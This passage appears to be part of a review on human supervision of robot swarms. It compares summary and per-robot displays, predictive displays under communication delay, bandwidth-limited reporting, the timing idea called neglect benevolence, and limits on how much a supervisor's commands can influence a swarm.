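These figures are from the 2020 preprint. The abstract of the 2021 journal version, also by Roundtree and colleagues, reports the same design and conclusion. *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024) cites the journal version and repeats the summary display's main results of 88.4 percent, 4.0 minutes and 89.9 percent, but does not give the individual display's results.

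Bhagat Smith and colleagues redesigned the summary display and tested two versions on 25 people, each of whom used both. Situation-awareness scores fell from 89.9 percent with the original summary display to about 64 percent, roughly the level of the old individual display. The researchers attributed the drop to harder decisions and harder questions. For example, they replaced a yes-or-no question about whether a colony was likely to pick a certain site with one that required identifying the right colony. If changing the questions can lower scores that much, the 25-point gap between the original displays is reliable only if both groups answered equivalent questions.

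The advantage may also depend on how the colonies make decisions. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree and colleagues tested each of the two displays with two decision-making algorithms, one that reached consensus by itself and a baseline that left this to the supervisor. No combination of algorithm and display was best on every aspect of transparency.

The study is persuasive as a comparison of two complete interfaces for one kind of task, but it does not establish that removing the dots caused the improvement. The quarters of the colony icon and the two-part site icons showed group-level facts that participants needed, and a display with those icons could also have kept the dots.

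### Density maps

In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people with at least a bachelor's degree two 35-second videos of 50 drones. The first showed the drones as black dots and the second as a density map. Participants rated the map higher on usability (36.8 against 31.9) and acceptance (34.6 against 29.7).

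They also picked a display for each of seven circumstances. Large majorities chose the density map for bigger swarms (79 of 100), for urgent tasks (72), and for showing motion and coverage (69). For detecting errors in the swarm, 74 preferred to see individual drones. They had no clear preference when communication was limited, when time was not short, or when the aim was transparency (56 chose the map).

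Everyone saw the dots first, so the map could have benefited from their familiarity with the scene. The participants also only watched, and never had to find an error or supervise a larger swarm. Their answers are therefore guesses about which display would help, and performance can differ from preference. In Roundtree's comparison, for instance, people made better choices with the display that was more mentally demanding.

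A density map can show where robots have been recently rather than where they are now. In the interface that Divband Soorati and colleagues later built, the supervisor receives information only from nearby drones. Each drone keeps a grid of 40 by 40 cells that records how confident it is in its information about each cell. Confidence rises when a drone visits a cell and decays over time, and drones combine their grids when they meet. A bright area on the supervisor's map therefore means that a drone visited recently and that news of the visit has spread, but the drone may have since moved on. The map helps the supervisor judge how well the swarm has covered an area, but a supervisor who took it for a map of current positions would look for the drones in the wrong places.

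Ahlskog (2024) reports a search-and-rescue study in which an interface guided by a heat map lowered cognitive load and raised trust. A map that guides a search does not have to show the swarm, so this result provides little evidence about whether to draw robots as dots or as densities.

More detail does not necessarily improve results, even when people like having it. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023), participants searched for casualties using data from a swarm. The group with access to high-quality data trusted the swarm more and had a higher workload than the other group, but the number of casualties they correctly identified did not differ significantly. The experiment varied the quality of the swarm's data, not how the display drew the robots. Still, the extra detail in a display that shows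 every robot can also increase workload and trust without improving task performance.

### When the robots' movement matters

Results for spatial swarms conflict. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier task in which people had to send a swarm to some places and keep it away from others. Summary displays did worse than displays of individual robots, with or without obstacles. But the same review reports that summaries did as well or better when the available bandwidth varied, and in a 2015 study by Seiffert and colleagues of how people perceive the structure of moving biological swarms.

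Summary shapes may have done poorly in steering because they contain space where there are no robots. When a swarm flows around a building in a U shape, its convex hull covers the building. A supervisor who sees only the hull can't tell whether the swarm is passing safely or about to collide. But the summaries also did worse when there were no obstacles, so this can't be the whole explanation. Steering also requires constant small corrections, and a shape computed from the whole group may change too slowly to show whether the first robots have begun to turn.

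Perceiving a swarm's structure is different because structure is a property of the whole group. Someone watching individual dots has to combine many movements into one judgement, and some people do this better than others. The review cites a 2018 study by Harvey and colleagues in which how people identified swarming behaviour varied with the velocities displayed and with characteristics of the observer, including gender. Brown and colleagues' flock display showed an estimated heading, so participants did not have to combine the movements themselves.

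In the colony task too, people with better spatial reasoning answered somewhat more questions correctly when they used the individual display, but the correlation was just 0.17. There was no such relationship with the summary display. Roundtree and colleagues count this as a major advantage of the summary, since an organisation can't always choose its supervisors for their spatial skills. With 28 people per display, however, it would be hard to tell a weak correlation from none.

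The evidence favours a summary when a supervisor has to track the state of several groups or choose between options, and a display of every robot when the supervisor has to guide robots around obstacles. Showing every robot should in principle also be better for finding faulty ones, but so far the evidence from people is mainly the 74 preferences.

### Combining the two in layers

A supervisor may need to do all of these things within a few minutes. A layered display starts with a summary and lets the supervisor inspect individual robots when they matter. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest this approach for their density map, with an additional view of individual drones for diagnosis.

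The best support for combining the two comes from research on control. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019) tested an interface for robots that carry objects together. Users could indicate where an object should go and let the swarm assign robots to it, or select individual robots to reassign them or replace failed ones. Controlling the objects was more effective than controlling only the robots, and having both options was highly effective. A person has to find a failed robot before replacing it, so it makes sense for the display to show individual robots as well as a summary.

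The simplest way to add a layer is a pop-up window, but the colony studies show that people who need the second layer all the time leave it open, and it covers the first. Bhagat Smith and colleagues therefore moved the most frequently needed facts onto the colony's icon. The new icon replaced four quarters of varying brightness with the name of the site with the most support and a bar that filled up as the colony approached a decision. Participants in the original study right-clicked on sites to open or close their windows 82 times on average, compared with 11 and 13 times with the two new versions. The share of ruled-out sites that were actually the best available fell from 44 percent to 13 and 7 percent. The tasks differed and the new displays also previewed the effects of commands, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the icon.

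A display can also show layers at the same time. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment that tested a display based on Gestalt principles, which describe how people see separate elements as a group. Participants who used it were faster to recognise when a swarm was performing at its best than those who saw only the robots' positions.

Another weakness of a window that opens on request is that the supervisor needs a reason to open it. If a swarm has split in two but the display shows a single ellipse, the supervisor sees nothing wrong and has no reason to ask for the individual robots. The computer has the positions that the summary leaves out, so it can sort the robots into clusters first and draw one ellipse for each. The two groups on the road would then appear as two small ellipses 100 metres apart, which would give the supervisor a reason to open the window.

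The display can also show a summary and add only the robots that the summary describes badly. Suppose it drew one arrow for the flock's average heading and a separate arrow for every robot more than 45 degrees off that average. In the flock with 90 robots flying east and ten flying north, the average heading is about 6 degrees north of east, so the ten northbound robots would appear as ten parallel arrows. In a flock with the same polarization but ordinary random scatter, about seven robots would cross the threshold, some to the left of the average and some to the right. A supervisor could distinguish the two cases much more easily by the directions of the separate arrows than by their number.

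## How can a display show what the swarm will do next?

Even a display that draws every robot shows only where the robots were when they last reported. Over a fast radio link, the delay is too short to matter. But under water, inside a collapsed building or on another planet, messages can take seconds or minutes to arrive, so the supervisor sees out-of-date positions. A predictive display adds a forecast of where the swarm will be.

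### Looking ahead by the length of the delay

Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. If it is 10 seconds in each direction, the screen shows the robots as they were 10 seconds ago. An order takes 10 seconds to reach them, and the first reports of its effect reach the screen 10 seconds later. Until those reports arrive, the supervisor cannot tell an order that is still on its way from one that never arrived.

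To choose the order well, the supervisor needs to know where the robots will be when they receive it, which is 20 seconds later than the moment on the screen. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time, and by noon it has already covered 5 of them. The simplest forecast therefore draws a second mark 10 metres ahead of each robot, along its last reported heading. If a robot reported position x and direction u (an arrow of length 1), moves at speed v, and each message takes L seconds, the mark belongs at

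x + 2Lv u

The forecast has to stop earlier when an order is already under way. Three seconds after noon, the screen shows the robots as they were 7 seconds before noon. They will act on the noon order 17 seconds after that moment, so the marks should be only 8.5 metres ahead. Marks any further ahead would show the robots continuing past the point where they will turn. As the robots on the screen advance, the forecast shortens at the same rate, so the mark for a robot on a straight course stays at the point where that robot will begin to turn.

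### Testing the forecast with 40 robots

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested this kind of forecast, drawn as a lighter shadow ahead of each robot. Twenty-one participants steered 40 simulated robots around an open 100 by 100 metre area containing 40 coloured targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it simultaneously from within 4 metres, so a scattered swarm could miss targets it drove past.

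Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on rules of attraction and repulsion that evened out their spacing. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. After ten minutes of training, each participant did the task once with no delay, once with a delay of 10 seconds each way, and once with the same delay plus the forecast. The order of the conditions was random, and each participant had a different map for each one.

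| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Without the forecast, delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = .021) and the area covered (p = .007). With the forecast, neither measure differed significantly from the condition without delay (p = .467 and .196), and Walker and colleagues conclude that the forecast removed the harmful effect of the delay.

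That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant difference among 21 people does not show that two conditions are equal. If the researchers used an ordinary t-test, a p-value of .467 means the true gap between the forecast and no delay could plausibly be anywhere from about two targets in the forecast's favour to about four against it. That range includes the 3.15 targets lost to delay, so the data are also compatible with a forecast that did nothing. The averages suggest that the forecast recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage.

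The 2012 paper reports no direct comparison between the forecast and plain delay, which would test whether the forecast helped. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, later wrote that participants found significantly more targets with the forecast than without it, but still did worse than with no delay. The averages follow that order, but the 2012 paper does not report either difference as significant. Walker may be relying on a further analysis of the experiment. A companion paper on the same experiment, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), concludes that the forecast helped to remove the effects of delay.

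Participants gave about a third fewer commands when there was a delay, with or without the forecast. The researchers call both drops significant, although the p-value with the forecast was .052, just above the usual .05 threshold. Each new heading brought new misreadings, so fewer commands gave the robots longer to agree, and the swarm was better connected in both delay conditions. The researchers see this as evidence of neglect benevolence. With a delay and no forecast, the better-connected swarm still found fewer targets, so a display that showed only connectivity would have misled supervisors about how the mission was going.

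Participants also relied on their own forecasts. They waited more than 20 seconds after a heading command before switching on the spacing rules only 27 percent of the time under plain delay and 30 percent of the time with the shadows. In most other cases, they acted before they could see the heading command's effect.

Predictive displays have a longer record with single vehicles. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites an experiment by Dybvik in which a simple predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20 percent. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) simulated one vehicle with a round-trip delay of half a second and compared a forecast that assumed constant velocity with one based on data from the vehicle's controller. Both restored the path the vehicle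 took without delay. A vehicle moves in nearly a straight line over half a second. In the swarm experiment, however, the round-trip delay was 40 times as long, and the robots reacted to one another throughout.

### Which data should a swarm send?

The quality of a forecast is limited by the reports it starts from, and communication links with long delays often have low bandwidth too. In Walker's example, 200 robots each report two coordinates, a heading and a speed as 16-bit numbers. One update takes 200 × 4 × 16 = 12,800 bits, so ten updates a second require 128,000 bits per second. Walker considers repeated updates of this size far beyond what many unexplored environments, such as the deep ocean, would allow.

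In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues asked 25 participants to guide 30 simulated robots under three levels of bandwidth. Six regions each contained one coloured target, and after ten minutes the participants had to match the colours to the regions.

With high bandwidth, every robot updated its position on the screen every half second. With medium bandwidth, the robots pooled their information locally and sent summaries. The screen showed an ellipse for their average location and spread, the standard deviation of their headings, and the percentage of robots that sensed each target. Up to four robots could report at a time, so groups that had broken away could still send summaries. With low bandwidth, one robot reported at a time and then passed the turn to a random neighbour. The screen kept the last 21 reports, some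 of which could come from the same robot.

Participants did as well with the summaries as with every robot's position, and worse with single reports. Nunnally and colleagues describe these task results only in words, so the size of the differences is unclear. *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012) gives the same ranking. With low bandwidth, participants also gave fewer commands and the swarm was less well connected, probably because participants had to wait for several reports before they could judge what the swarm was doing.

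The single reports were also a biased sample. Robots with many neighbours got the turn to report more often, so the screen mostly showed the well-connected middle of the swarm. A robot drifting away on its own was the least likely to appear, although its position would have been the most useful warning of a split.

In this experiment, more commands went with better connectivity, the opposite of the pattern under latency. Participants here sent the robots towards a point instead of setting a heading, and some learned to click often near the swarm's centre, which drew the robots together. The number of commands is therefore a poor measure of how well someone controls a swarm unless one also knows what the commands do.

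Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, had participants forecast the swarm's state themselves and varied what the display showed of its current state. Walker's dissertation describes in detail an experiment with the same design and conclusion. The 26 participants watched 256 simulated robots gather, flock or disperse for 30 seconds. On a touch screen, they drew the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end, and could revise it as they watched. Each participant saw every combination of behaviour and display twice. Accuracy was the area shared by the drawn and actual outlines, divided by the total area the two covered.

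| Display | Numbers sent per update | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading of every robot | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre, with ellipses around the whole swarm and its middle half | 34 | 51.2% |
| Up to eight leaders on the edge | up to 16 | 45.5% |
| Leaders spread through the swarm | 2 to 256 | 46.9% |

Participants forecast as accurately from the centre and ellipses as from full information, using less than a twentieth of the data. Their forecasts were significantly less accurate with either leader display. The statistical tests treated about 1,650 forecasts from 26 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results, but the 0.7-point gap between the first two displays is small. Most participants still preferred to see every robot.

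The positions of the eight leaders on the edge define the outer ellipse. Participants who saw the leaders therefore had enough information to picture that ellipse, but they did better when the computer drew it. The ellipse display also had an inner ellipse and a centre mark, which may explain some of the difference. If a link can carry only eight positions, the supervisor's computer can still draw an ellipse from them without using more bandwidth.

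The accuracy score depends heavily on the size of the area the swarm covers. If the swarm fills a circle with a 10-metre radius and the participant draws that circle 5 metres off, the score is 52 percent. With a 30-metre radius, the same error scores 81 percent. This helps explain why participants scored 66 percent on dispersing swarms but only 43 percent on gathering swarms and 40 percent on flocks. The score is useful for comparing displays of the same behaviour, but not for judging which behaviour is easiest to predict.

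Early forecasts are more useful because they leave time to act, but they were harder to make. In the first 15 seconds, accuracy for flocks was only 25 percent, and across all behaviours the four displays no longer differed significantly. An ellipse shows where a flock is but not which heading its members will agree on.

The best data to send also depend on the task. In a third experiment, Walker had 21 participants steer a flock past obstacles to a goal. This time, participants who saw only leaders spread through the swarm reached the goal as quickly as with full information or ellipses. They were slower only when the leaders shown were on the edge. People estimated the flock's heading best when they saw every robot. Neither of these experiments included a communication delay, so they don't show how well the data work when they are 10 seconds old.

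### Recognising the pattern from a few robots

Another way to save bandwidth is to have a computer identify the swarm's pattern from a few robots and send only the pattern's name. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, tested this with a classifier like the one described earlier, which uses turning rates and neighbour counts. The classifier works even if the robots don't know where they are or which way they face.

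The classifier uses Bayes' rule: for each possible pattern, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability of every observation under that pattern, then picks the pattern with the largest product. In simulated swarms of 200, a robot in a ring had 19 neighbours on average with a standard deviation of 4, and a robot in a flock had 47 with a standard deviation of 12. If both counts follow bell curves, a count of 25 is about 5.8 times as likely in a ring as in a flock. If the two patterns were equally likely beforehand, one robot with 25 neighbours makes a ring 85 percent probable. A second robot with the same count raises this to 97 percent if the two counts are independent. The true figure would be lower for two robots side by side, because they have many neighbours in common.

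Brown and Goodrich tested the method on 100 simulations of 100 robots, 53 of which formed rings and 47 flocks. The method was very accurate once the pattern had settled but extremely inaccurate five seconds into a simulation. Many swarms that became rings first stretched out like a flock and then folded round. Many that became flocks began so elongated that their robots had few neighbours and looked like members of a ring. A forecast that extended the current shape would have been wrong in the same cases.

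The method also did worse on the swarm model of Couzin and colleagues, whose rings are more tightly packed and so have neighbour counts closer to those of a flock. Most errors were flocks misclassified as rings. The classifier needed several samples from each of more than ten robots to become accurate. *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning* (Berger, Seversky and Brown, 2016) addresses the harder problem of recognising a pattern from a few robots before the pattern has settled. Its method represents the swarm's collective motion with a small number of underlying components.

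People can recognise patterns through a lot of noise. In another of Walker's experiments, 72 participants watched videos of 2,048 robots, some of which moved at random. On average, participants could still name the behaviour when 85 percent of the robots moved at random. Those who watched for longer recognised flocks through more noise, probably because flocking robots take time to agree on a direction. But participants were worse at identifying fully random motion than any of the real behaviours, which suggests that a supervisor may see a pattern where there is none.

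### Where straight lines go wrong

Straight-line forecasts leave out the robots' reactions to one another. Suppose two robots misread a command and set off from almost the same place, one heading 60 degrees too far left and the other 60 degrees too far right. After 20 seconds at 0.5 metres per second, a straight-line forecast puts them about 17 metres apart. If they average their headings after two seconds, as in the experiment by Walker and colleagues, they end up less than 2 metres apart. A supervisor who believed the forecast might give a new command to correct a swarm that was about to line up by itself.

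The opposite error can occur when a swarm splits. If a flock is 6 metres from a wide building and its robots are programmed to turn aside only when 3 metres away, the 20-second forecast puts its marks 4 metres inside the building. But some robots will turn left and others right. Forecasting the centre of the flock instead of each robot does not solve this, because the average of the two routes also runs through the building.

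A third kind of error occurs when the swarm changes pattern. Straight lines make even a steady ring seem to spread out, as in the earlier example. When a ring is opening into a flock, they also fail to show that the robots are about to leave together.

### Simulating the swarm forward

Walker suggests that taking the robots' interactions into account might improve on the 2012 forecast. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) similarly proposes predictive displays based on the swarm's dynamics and on information about bandwidth. The direct way to do this is forward simulation. The supervisor's computer starts a copy of the swarm from the last reported positions and headings, then applies the robots' own rules in small time steps until a new command would arrive. It can insert commands already in transit at the times when the robots will receive them,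 so the forecast no longer has to stop when they arrive.

The same simulation can also help supervisors predict the effect of their own input. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* distinguishes this task from understanding the swarm's state, and calls both very challenging. The shadows in the 2012 experiment showed where the robots would go if nobody intervened. With forward simulation, a supervisor could test a left turn on the simulated swarm before ordering it.

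Missing information should be a bigger obstacle to simulating the swarm than computing power. Walker's simulator could run up to 16,384 robots at 60 steps per second on one graphics card. Each robot checks its distance to every other, so a swarm of 256 needs only about one four-thousandth as many checks. That leaves enough computing power to run many copies of the simulation much faster than the real swarm moves. But a simulation that does not include a fallen wall or a broken motor will send its robots through the wall and keep the robot with the broken motor moving.

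A learned predictor estimates the future from examples of past movement and does not need the robots' rules, but the mission may differ from the examples. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) presents a method that checks during a mission whether a system is on course to meet formal requirements about where it should be and when. The method includes a margin for differences between training and actual conditions, and a larger margin protects against larger differences. One of the paper's tests used simulated drones flying through obstacles, with a reference speed of 6 in training and 5.9 in the test, which is a small change compared with losing a tenth of the swarm.

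A supervisor may care more about when the job will be done than about where each robot will be. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024), 60 participants managed a simulated swarm of drones that delivered parcels. They could add drones at extra cost or remove them to save money, and some also saw the estimated completion time for the number of drones in use. According to the study, these forecasts can improve the performance of human-swarm teams. *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger evaluation with 180 participants.

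Forecasting is simpler when robots follow an explicit plan. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps break a mission into subtasks for individual robots. People can correct the system's interpretation of the surroundings, the division into tasks and the final assignments. Software then checks whether the robots are keeping to the required times and order. A display for such a team can show the next step from the plan.

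### How errors grow and how to draw them

If a robot's reported heading is wrong by 10 degrees, a straight-line forecast is off by 1.7 metres after 10 metres of travel and by twice that after 20. If 40 robots have independent errors of this size, the errors mostly cancel when the forecast positions are averaged, so the forecast of the swarm's centre after 10 metres is typically off by only 1.7/√40, or about 0.3 metres. The group's position is therefore easier to forecast than any one robot's.

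An error common to all the robots does not cancel. In the bandwidth experiment by Nunnally and colleagues, robots misread each command with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. If all 30 robots average their headings with equal weight, the heading they agree on has a standard deviation of 60/√30, or about 11 degrees. An error of that size moves the whole swarm nearly 2 metres sideways for every 10 metres travelled. For a group of five that has lost contact with the rest, the standard deviation is 27 degrees. Nobody can know the direction of a new turn more precisely than this until the first reports of it come back. This is a good reason to end a simple forecast where a pending command takes effect, or to show much more uncertainty after that point.

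The largest errors occur when a swarm could settle into either of two patterns. Brown and Goodrich measure this uncertainty with what they call expressive entropy:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of each pattern that can emerge under the swarm's current settings. If a ring and a flock are equally likely, H is 1 bit, and the settings don't indicate which will form. If one has a probability of 90 percent, H drops to 0.47 bits. Brown and Goodrich recommend running swarms near the maximum H because that makes it easier to switch them between patterns, but it also makes the outcome hardest to forecast before the swarm has settled. Once a ring has formed, it tends to persist, so a display can safely forecast a ring for the next 20 seconds unless something disturbs it.

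The most cautious way to show uncertainty about a robot's position is to draw a circle that must contain the robot. The circle is centred on the last reported position, and its radius is the robot's top speed multiplied by the age of the report. At 0.5 metres per second, the radius is 5 metres after 10 seconds and 59 metres after 118 seconds. Walker gives one-way delays of 3 to 22 minutes for Mars, so the radius would already be 90 to 660 metres when a report arrives.

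Designers can keep the circles small by limiting the age of reports. In *iHERO* (2024), exploring robots plan their movements and meetings so that the operator's information never exceeds a chosen age. In tests, the oldest information was 118 seconds old with a limit of 120 seconds, and 227 seconds old with a limit of 240. The limit reduces how far ahead the display has to predict, but robots that travel to pass on data have less time to explore.

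Circles show everywhere a robot could be, without showing which positions are likely. To show likely positions, a computer can run the forward simulation many times with slightly different starting positions, headings and random errors, and draw the outcomes as faint outlines. If 55 of 100 simulated flocks pass a building on the left and 45 on the right, the display should show two routes labelled 55 and 45 percent. A single average route would go through the building, and a wide band would suggest that the swarm might end up inside it. With 100 runs, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points.

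Those percentages cover only the sources of error included in the simulation. If the simulation has the wrong rule for avoiding walls, all 100 runs may produce the same wrong route. Delay makes forecasts easy to check. With 10 seconds of latency each way, the robots' actual positions reach the screen 20 seconds after the forecast appeared. The computer can then count how often the swarm was inside the region marked as 90 percent likely. If that happens only 60 percent of the time, the regions are too small, and the display should widen them before the supervisor relies on them again.

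## When should a supervisor intervene, and when wait?

If a forecast shows that a disordered swarm will soon organize itself, the supervisor does better to wait. Walker and colleagues named this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence" in 2012.

When a supervisor leaves a swarm alone, its performance can rise for a while and then fall. For example, a flock may need 20 seconds alone to agree on a heading, but fly out of the search area if nobody steers it for five minutes. The supervisor then has a reason to wait at first and a deadline for acting. The older idea of neglect tolerance, which underlies the fan-out formula, is the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls. It assumes that neglect only makes performance worse.

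### What waiting gains and costs

Suppose a flock whose robots move at 0.5 metres per second has just received a new heading, and the robots' headings differ by up to 80 degrees. This disagreement halves every 5 seconds as the robots average their headings. The supervisor also wants the flock to spread out, but that command would stop the averaging and freeze any remaining disagreement.

| Wait before second command | Disagreement locked in | Gap that opens between the two robots over the next 10 m | Distance travelled before spreading out |
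|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80° | 12.9 m | 0 m |
| 5 s | 40° | 6.8 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 s | 20° | 3.5 m | 5 m |
| 20 s | 5° | 0.9 m | 10 m |

During every 5 seconds of waiting, the swarm travels 2.5 metres in a tight bunch, which searches less ground. Disagreement falls by about 14 percent of its current value per second, so each 5 seconds removes only half as much as the 5 seconds before. When to intervene depends on how the supervisor values time against agreement. If a second's delay is as bad as 1 degree of disagreement, waiting stops being worthwhile after 17 seconds, when about 7 degrees remain. If a second is as bad as 5 degrees, the supervisor should act after only 6 seconds, with 36 degrees remaining.

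Participants in the latency experiment by Walker and colleagues faced a similar choice about how often to follow a heading command with the spacing rules. Swarms strayed further from the intended heading if their operators used the rules after most heading commands, and covered less ground if their operators seldom used them.

### The formal definition

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, and co-author Sycara presents the definition in a lecture, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016). The definition starts from the swarm's dynamics, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, one human command and a set of goal states. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence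 if it has at least one such state.

When the measure is time, let T(x, d) be the total time to reach the goal from state x if the supervisor waits d seconds before giving the command. State x is neglect benevolent if

T(x, d) < T(x, 0) for some d > 0

Waiting can help even when a command doesn't freeze anything, because the swarm may pass close to the new goal on its way to the old one. Suppose a swarm is 100 metres wide and shrinking towards a point, with its width halving every 10 seconds, and the supervisor now wants it to be 40 metres wide. After the command, the difference between the swarm's width and 40 metres halves every 10 seconds, and the swarm reaches its goal when that difference is within 1 metre.

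If the supervisor gives the command immediately, the swarm needs 59 seconds. If the supervisor waits 13 seconds, the swarm is already about 40 metres wide, and the command only has to keep it there. After 20 seconds it has shrunk to 25 metres and has to grow again, so the total is again 59 seconds, and any longer wait is worse than acting at once.

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to act. According to Sycara, the proof covers every stable linear system whose rules stay the same over time. It guarantees only that waiting helps from some states. Real swarms also lose communication links and meet walls, which can make their dynamics nonlinear.

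Sycara gives two examples of why the timing of a command matters. In one, a command sent as soon as the goal changed split the swarm, and only four robots reached the new goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed. In the other, robots had to change formation in a room. The best time to send the command was at 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early.

### Can people learn the timing?

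Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested people's timing with a task in which a swarm moves towards one shape and the supervisor has to divert it to another. A computer can calculate the best moment for the command, so the study compared that with the moment each person chose. People learned to approximate the best timing, but *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports that people in the experiment almost always acted too early. A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one, because a prompt to wait slightly longer would help most people.

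The task is hard to do by eye. Sycara explains that people recognise a flock because its members move alike, but robots changing formation move in different directions and provide few such cues. The 2015 experiment found that displays could improve performance by showing the consensus variables, the values on which the robots are trying to agree.

In one common method of forming shapes, each robot has a target position relative to the shape's centre. If a robot's target is 10 metres east of the centre and the robot is now 12 metres east of a landmark, its current position implies a centre 2 metres east of the landmark. The robots average these implied centres, and the shape is complete when the centres all coincide. A display could draw each implied centre as a dot, so the supervisor would see a cloud of dots shrinking to a point instead of a confusing movement of robots.

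The same dots could help with timing. If the display calculates them for the new shape while the robots are still forming the old one, the dots cluster most tightly when the swarm passes closest to the new shape. That is a good moment to send the command, though not always the best, because a small error between two poorly connected halves of the swarm can take longer to correct than a large one between neighbouring robots.

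A computer could also choose the moment, as Nagavalli and colleagues suggested in 2014. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017) presents an algorithm that selects a series of swarm behaviours and the duration of each. But people may not want such help. Li and colleagues asked 21 people to plan a route for ten simulated robots as a series of behaviours, such as flocking north or gathering, with a duration for each. Eleven could enter the durations and let an algorithm choose the behaviours. On average, they used the algorithm for only a quarter of their plans, and they did not find shorter routes than the other ten.

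The algorithm took up to 8 seconds to respond. If the durations were too short for the robots to reach the goal, it could lead them towards the goal but leave them behind an obstacle, which made it look unreliable. The person chose the timing, so the experiment does not show whether people would accept help with timing.

### How much influence should a supervisor have?

Timing matters less if a badly timed command can do little damage. Kolling's foraging experiment, which had 32 participants, compared two ways of giving commands. With selection control, the participant drew a rectangle around some robots and told them what to do. With beacon control, the participant placed a beacon that imposed a behaviour on every robot within range until the participant removed it. In each five-minute mission, the robots had to find and collect information that appeared at random places and then decayed.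 In open terrain, the participants did worse than a simple swarm on its own.

The table shows the average percentage of the available information that swarms of 100 robots collected. The wandering robots changed direction only when they hit something or reached the limit of a communication link, so they behaved as they would if the supervisor deployed them and then did nothing. The seeking robots spread out, moved towards information and called nearby robots to help.

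| Map | Selection | Beacons | Wandering, no supervisor | Seeking, no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0 | 38.4 | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| Two rooms | 37.5 | 32.8 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| Cluttered | 35.6 | 30.6 | 33.6 | 60.4 |
| Structured | 35.4 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 40.0 |
| Cluttered, structured and unmapped | 36.5 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 61.2 |

On the first two maps, participants would have done better to leave the robots alone. On the other three, they did not do significantly better or worse than the wandering robots. The participants' inexperience explains part of this, since an experienced operator who had helped build the system collected 72 percent on the open map with selection control. The seeking robots also had an advantage, because their designers knew the task in advance and the participants' robots had no automatic seeking behaviour.

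Giving more commands does not seem to have lowered scores. With selection control, participants who gave more commands tended to score higher, though this fell just short of significance. A beacon command affected 30 robots on average and a selection 10, and participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45). Beacons also kept redirecting robots that wandered into range later, so a mistake could continue to do harm after the participant had turned to something else. These are correlations, and weaker participants may simply have used larger beacons.

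Crandall and colleagues argue that a supervisor with full authority becomes a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has none. They propose shared control, in which robots treat a command as another piece of information. For example, if a supervisor knows that a colony's hub will soon be in danger, a beacon can draw scouts towards safer ground. If the beacon is too weak, the colony may choose a good site inside the danger area, and if it is too strong, the colony may settle for a poor site beside the beacon. Their design therefore lets robots ignore a beacon with some probability, makes beacons expire, and makes the supervisor wait before placing another. The wait also stops the supervisor from rapidly correcting a colony that has not yet reacted to the last command.

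Crandall and colleagues' display is a ring around the hub that bulges in the directions more robots have taken. A supervisor can drag part of the ring outwards to send more scouts that way, and the ring previews how many would go. The display uses only information the hub can collect, since simple robots cannot report their positions from far away. The researchers presented it as a preliminary design with mock-up images and did not test it with users.

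Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall used a version of the ring in a later experiment, reported in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). They had 36 people help a simulated colony of 100 robots find the best site. The ring showed how many robots were leaving and returning in each direction, but participants couldn't see the robots themselves once they left the hub. One group could have eight beacons active at a time and another only one. A third group could also have only one, but software limited how many robots could follow the beacon until earlier ones returned.

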